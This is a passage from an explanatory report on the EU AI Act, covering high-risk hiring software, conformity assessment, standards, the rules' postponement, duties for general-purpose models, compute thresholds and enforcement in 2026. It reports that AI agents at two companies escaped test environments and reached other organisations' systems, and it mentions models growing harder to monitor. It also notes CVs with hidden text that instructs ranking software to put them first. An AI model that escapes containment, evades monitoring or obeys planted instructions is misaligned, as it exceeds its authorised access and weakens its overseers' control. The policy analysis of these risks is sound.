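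| 12 | Record events automatically | Make it possible to trace how a ranking came about |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | State how accurate it is, and for which groups it works less well |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let recruiters override a score, and warn them against trusting it too readily |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist a CV with hidden text that instructs the software to rank it first |

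Checking for bias may require data that the provider would normally have to avoid using, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, permits its use where anonymised or synthetic data would not suffice. The provider must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone, and delete it after correcting the bias. Employers may now run such checks under the same conditions, but the article does not require them to.

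None of these articles specifies how much bias or error is too much. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, without access to its internals.

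The test estimates how often small random changes to an input produce a wrong answer. Its proof of concept is an automatic braking system, and it suits braking much better than hiring. A hiring tool that consistently ranks women lower could easily pass, because its answers would be stable. Recruitment would need a different measure, perhaps the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted. The Act leaves the provider to decide what gap is tolerable, at least until there are standards.

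### Who checks, and against what

The provider of the ranking tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Once the tool is in use, the provider must monitor how it performs and, under the European Commission's reading of Article 73, report serious incidents to national authorities.

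Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can require an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*. A provider of biometric systems may assess them itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. AI in products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. If that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following product standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

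Existing notified bodies for products can temporarily assess AI too. The 2026 recitals allow this for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself only requires the bodies to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The article's version makes more sense, because the period in the recitals would end six months before the product rules begin.

*Harmonised standards* turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures and tests. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to prove compliance without that presumption.

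CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, is writing the standards for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The organisations missed both deadlines. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The published standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider cannot use it to determine whether a ranking tool is accurate or fair enough.

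JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers do not usually assess risks to fundamental rights, and a committee that sets a tolerable level of discrimination would be making a political choice.

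### What the employer has to do

Article 26 requires an employer to use the ranking tool according to its instructions and assign trained, competent people to oversee it. The employer must also make sure that any data it enters is suitable, keep the logs for at least six months, stop using the tool if it appears to pose a serious risk, and tell applicants that the tool is being used. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

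A recruiter may instead paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to meet every obligation in the table above for software it did not build and cannot inspect. Whether this use changes the chatbot's intended purpose is debatable, but if it did not, no one would have those obligations, which can hardly be the aim. The original provider must normally help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have good reason to include that restriction in their terms.

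Under Article 27, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system in any Annex III area except critical infrastructure. The same applies to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore needs an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool on far more people does not.

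The fundamental rights impact assessment describes how and for how long the deployer will use the system, who may suffer what harm, who will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. The European Commission opened a consultation on a draft template on 16 November 2026, which runs until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The template is a questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. They can refer to a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. The questionnaire makes the duty easier to meet, but it also makes it easier to treat the assessment as a formality. ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, had asked the Commission to require that the people who perform these assessments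 have expertise in fundamental rights or get help.

### Is self-assessment too weak?

Critics object that companies are poor judges of the products they sell. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. For example, the provider of a ranking tool decides how to test it and whether it passes. A provider using the Article 6(3) exemption even decides whether the requirements apply.

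Self-assessment is common in product law, and outside assessors would not necessarily do better, because few are ready to assess AI and, without agreed thresholds, they would have to apply the same vague wording. The Act relies instead on later checks by authorities, which can demand the documentation and impose fines. Equality bodies can obtain the documentation through these authorities.

Those checks work better for injuries than for discrimination. When a medical device harms a patient, somebody usually notices. When hiring software ranks an applicant low, the applicant gets the same rejection as others, and only a comparison of hundreds of candidates would reveal a pattern. The objection is therefore strongest in the areas where Annex III relies on self-assessment.

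The EU has weakened the public register, making it less useful to outsiders. The Commission wanted to stop registering exempted systems. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but removed from it the provider's short summary of why its system is not high-risk. Journalists and researchers can see which exemption a provider claims, but only an authority can demand the reasons.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied this restriction to a credit score on which lenders drew heavily, so it may also cover a ranking that recruiters follow mechanically. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injury, property damage and lost data without proof of fault,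 but it does not cover lost job opportunities. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025, would have helped more people like the rejected applicant by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. Claimants now depend on national rules of proof and on discrimination law.

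### How many systems, and at what cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems used in company departments such as marketing and personnel. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The sample was not random, and the study predates the final exemption and the Commission's guidelines.

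Cost estimates vary with what they include. The impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000–7,500, for a total of roughly 5–9% of the system's value. A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A large company can spread that cost over many products, but a start-up with one ranking tool may pay more for the management system than for the tool. Both forecasts predate the final rules, and no one can measure real costs until providers start to comply.

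Small firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and most SMEs may simplify parts of their quality management. Companies can test systems in a regulatory sandbox before selling them, and the AI Office may now open one for the systems it supervises.

### The argument over the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

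The European Commission based its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and notified bodies. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also due on 2 February 2026 but came out in draft on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). Applying the rules anyway would have made companies pay for compliance work that they might have to redo once the standards arrived. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save €297–433 million, but it did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real options to compare.

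The delay was part of a wider Commission plan to loosen digital rules, which more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed. Opponents of the delay could point out that companies had known the high-risk requirements since 2024 and that people would keep applying for jobs and loans in the meantime. The treatment of systems already on sale strengthens their case, because any ranking tool that reaches the market in time and keeps its design is exempt permanently rather than for 16 months.

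The Commission wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. In their deal of 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council dropped that trigger and made the deadlines the starting dates. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they stop slow standards work from delaying the law automatically. But the rules could now start with most of the standards still missing, even though the lack of standards was the reason for postponing them.

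Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would loosen it, while the civil-society groups would tighten it. She is largely right that the changes are cosmetic for the ranking tool, which keeps its place in Annex III and faces almost the same requirements under Articles 9 to 15. But a maker of industrial robots gained more than time, because most of the Act no longer applies directly to its machines.

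## General-purpose AI models and systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal based its duties on a system's intended purpose, so it had no rules for a model that could screen job applicants, write poetry and debug software. The Council's position of December 2022 covered "general purpose AI systems" but left the Commission to set the duties for them later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted that position. Parliament had another six months to respond, and its text of June 2023 went much further. It would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in it.

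### The fight over foundation models

Google and Microsoft wanted responsibility to fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to a lobbying paper that TIME published in June 2023. The two best-known European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, argued that the law should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. They feared that American rivals could absorb compliance costs that would cripple a start-up. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, advocated for the company.

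Civil-society groups wanted the law to place duties on a model's original developer. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and dozens of researchers argued that companies building on someone else's model cannot fix flaws in its training data. They asked lawmakers not to let developers disclaim responsibility by contract. Writers' and musicians' organisations wanted to know whose work developers had used to train the models.

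In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules. Developers would publish a technical description of each model and face no penalties at first. Parliament's officials had already walked out of one meeting over the three governments' objections.

The December trilogue agreed on two tiers of duties. Developers of all general-purpose models would have duties on documentation and copyright, and developers of the most capable models would also have to manage risk. Developers could use a code of practice to show compliance, and open-source developers got a partial exemption. The duties are binding and carry fines, so the three governments lost on their main point. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral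 as Europe's independent alternative.

### Which models count, and the basic duties

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly, so the European Commission's guidelines use an indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is typically the amount of computing used to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold may qualify if it does many different tasks well.

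Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these three duties if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, the weights are public, and the model does not have systemic-risk status.

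The copyright duties apply to open-source models too. EU law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, so a provider needs a policy for recognising and respecting those opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped internet domains by volume of content, with a shorter list for small firms. A novelist could learn from the summary that the provider had scraped a pirate library, but not whether it had copied a particular book.

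### How a model gets systemic-risk status

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

*Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission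 should consider, including the model's size, training data, types of input and output, and how many people and businesses use it.

A common approximation shows where the line falls:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives:

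6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But recital 111 also counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so the smaller model would reach the threshold if that work used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

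A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. Because developers budget for computing in advance, they can know this long before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

It is unclear what a provider must disprove to avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model on its capabilities alone, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 52 supports this reading, since it lets a provider argue that a model over the threshold presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". On this reading, a very capable model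 with few users and strong safeguards might avoid classification. The European Commission accepts in principle that a provider can rely on reasons other than weak capabilities, but weak capabilities are the only argument it describes in detail.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing (red-teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack. Open-source providers are not exempt from these duties.

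### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not normally take over the original developer's duties. The European Commission sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A hospital that adapted the model with a billion tokens of medical text would use less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, but if it modified a systemic-risk model, it also takes on the Article 55 duties.

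The compute threshold spares small firms, but compute is a better measure of effort than of danger. Removing an open model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, which would leave whoever does it far below the threshold. The original provider has to anticipate such changes in its risk assessment.

### A biology model and models kept inside the laboratory

ESM3, a protein-design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, was trained using about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of its specific inputs and outputs. Annex XIII supports this argument by listing biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider.

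It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. All its tasks concern proteins, and it does not produce language, images or video, so it fails the Commission's 10^23 indicator despite using ten times that much compute. However, under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training count as general, and the largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion. The recital gives the Commission room to designate the model, but the Commission would still have to find capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A protein model cannot match their breadth, so the Commission would have to rely on impact, such as help with designing a toxin.

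The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission treats internal use as placing on the market only if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens every message to a public chatbot therefore probably counts as placed on the market, while one that only helps researchers design the next model probably does not, even if it could carry out cyberattacks.

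Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. Developers that plan to release a model therefore have reason to manage risks early, but those that plan to keep it to themselves may have no duties for it. This is a serious gap if the main danger is theft or loss of control.

### The Code of Practice

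The Code of Practice supplies the practical detail that Articles 53 and 55 mostly leave out. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Campaigners complained that separate workshops with the drafters gave model providers too much influence. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights optional. The final version was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

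The Code's transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to obey machine-readable opt-outs, avoid pirate sites and accept complaints from rights holders. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and always requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and send the AI Office a report before release. They normally also need outside evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

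Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

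Signing the Code of Practice has limited legal effect. The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so providers may rely on it to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard would give them a legal presumption of compliance. Signatories can expect fewer questions from the Commission, which must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as companies that did.

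### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year, the AI Office helped providers comply but could not force them to cooperate. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI offered access voluntarily while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for its Mythos model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models through technical access that can include source code, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also end a case by making a provider's commitments binding.

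Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the limit would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph gives a lower limit for withholding information, but Article 101 applies the same one to that offence.)

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

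That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

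In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Any case against the companies would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to incidents inside a laboratory. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on the market, because its provider would then have a continuing duty to manage its risks. For an unreleased model, the Commission would need to argue that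 the failure reveals a weakness in how the company manages risk for the models it sells.

### Objections from safety researchers

Safety researchers object that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the threshold is static while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a leading model trained three years after one at the threshold would use 64 times as much. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. It can also miss dangerous models, because better methods let smaller models match older, larger ones, and because some models gain much of their ability from extra compute used when answering questions, which does not count as training.

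The Act's defenders can reply that training compute is only a first filter. Developers know it before a model exists, and it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and must update the threshold when technology makes it obsolete. This reply is good in principle, but officials can designate a dangerous model below the threshold only if they notice it, and its developer doesn't have to notify them.

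The system also relies heavily on providers' own declarations. The provider calculates its own compute, runs most of its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three AI policy organisations (the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. The AI Office can demand access and fine a company for misleading answers, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These measures make lying risky, but an honest provider can still design a weak test, and it takes experts to detect the weakness.

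The AI Office has few people to supervise general-purpose AI models. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is hiring, and the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, most of them academics, can help with evaluations. But the panel members are part-time advisers, and the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office many more systems to supervise.

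### Objections from industry

Companies complain that the rules are vague. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly argues that the Code requires measurable risk tiers but gives too little guidance on turning them into working risk management. However, precise tests would quickly become outdated, and vague rules also benefit providers by letting them choose their own methods. The complaint is weaker when a company also objects to the detailed Code, which is meant to clarify its duties.

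The burden of compliance costs depends on the size of the model. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $60 million at $2 an hour. Twenty compliance specialists at $200,000 each would add $4 million a year. Developers that can afford to train such a model can afford the specialists, and smaller developers mostly avoid the expensive duties. The cost is a more serious concern for a European company about to cross the threshold for the first time, because it has fewer customers to spread it across.

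The claim that the rules drive AI away from Europe is hard to test. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, before the rules applied, and mainly blamed uncertainty over data protection law. Most of the largest American developers signed the Code and kept selling in Europe. Delayed releases could still hurt European businesses that depend on those models.

### Influence outside Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. General-purpose models fit this theory because a developer that tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks has little reason to use the results only in Europe. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the Code does. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had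 safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them, so companies also influenced the EU's rules. The US government has also become more hostile. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned of "a very big price", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. EU leaders are now seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which suggests that the Act is not spreading by itself. The Act probably affects the paperwork and testing of companies that sell in Europe more than it affects other governments, and it gives developers that don't sell there little reason to change anything.
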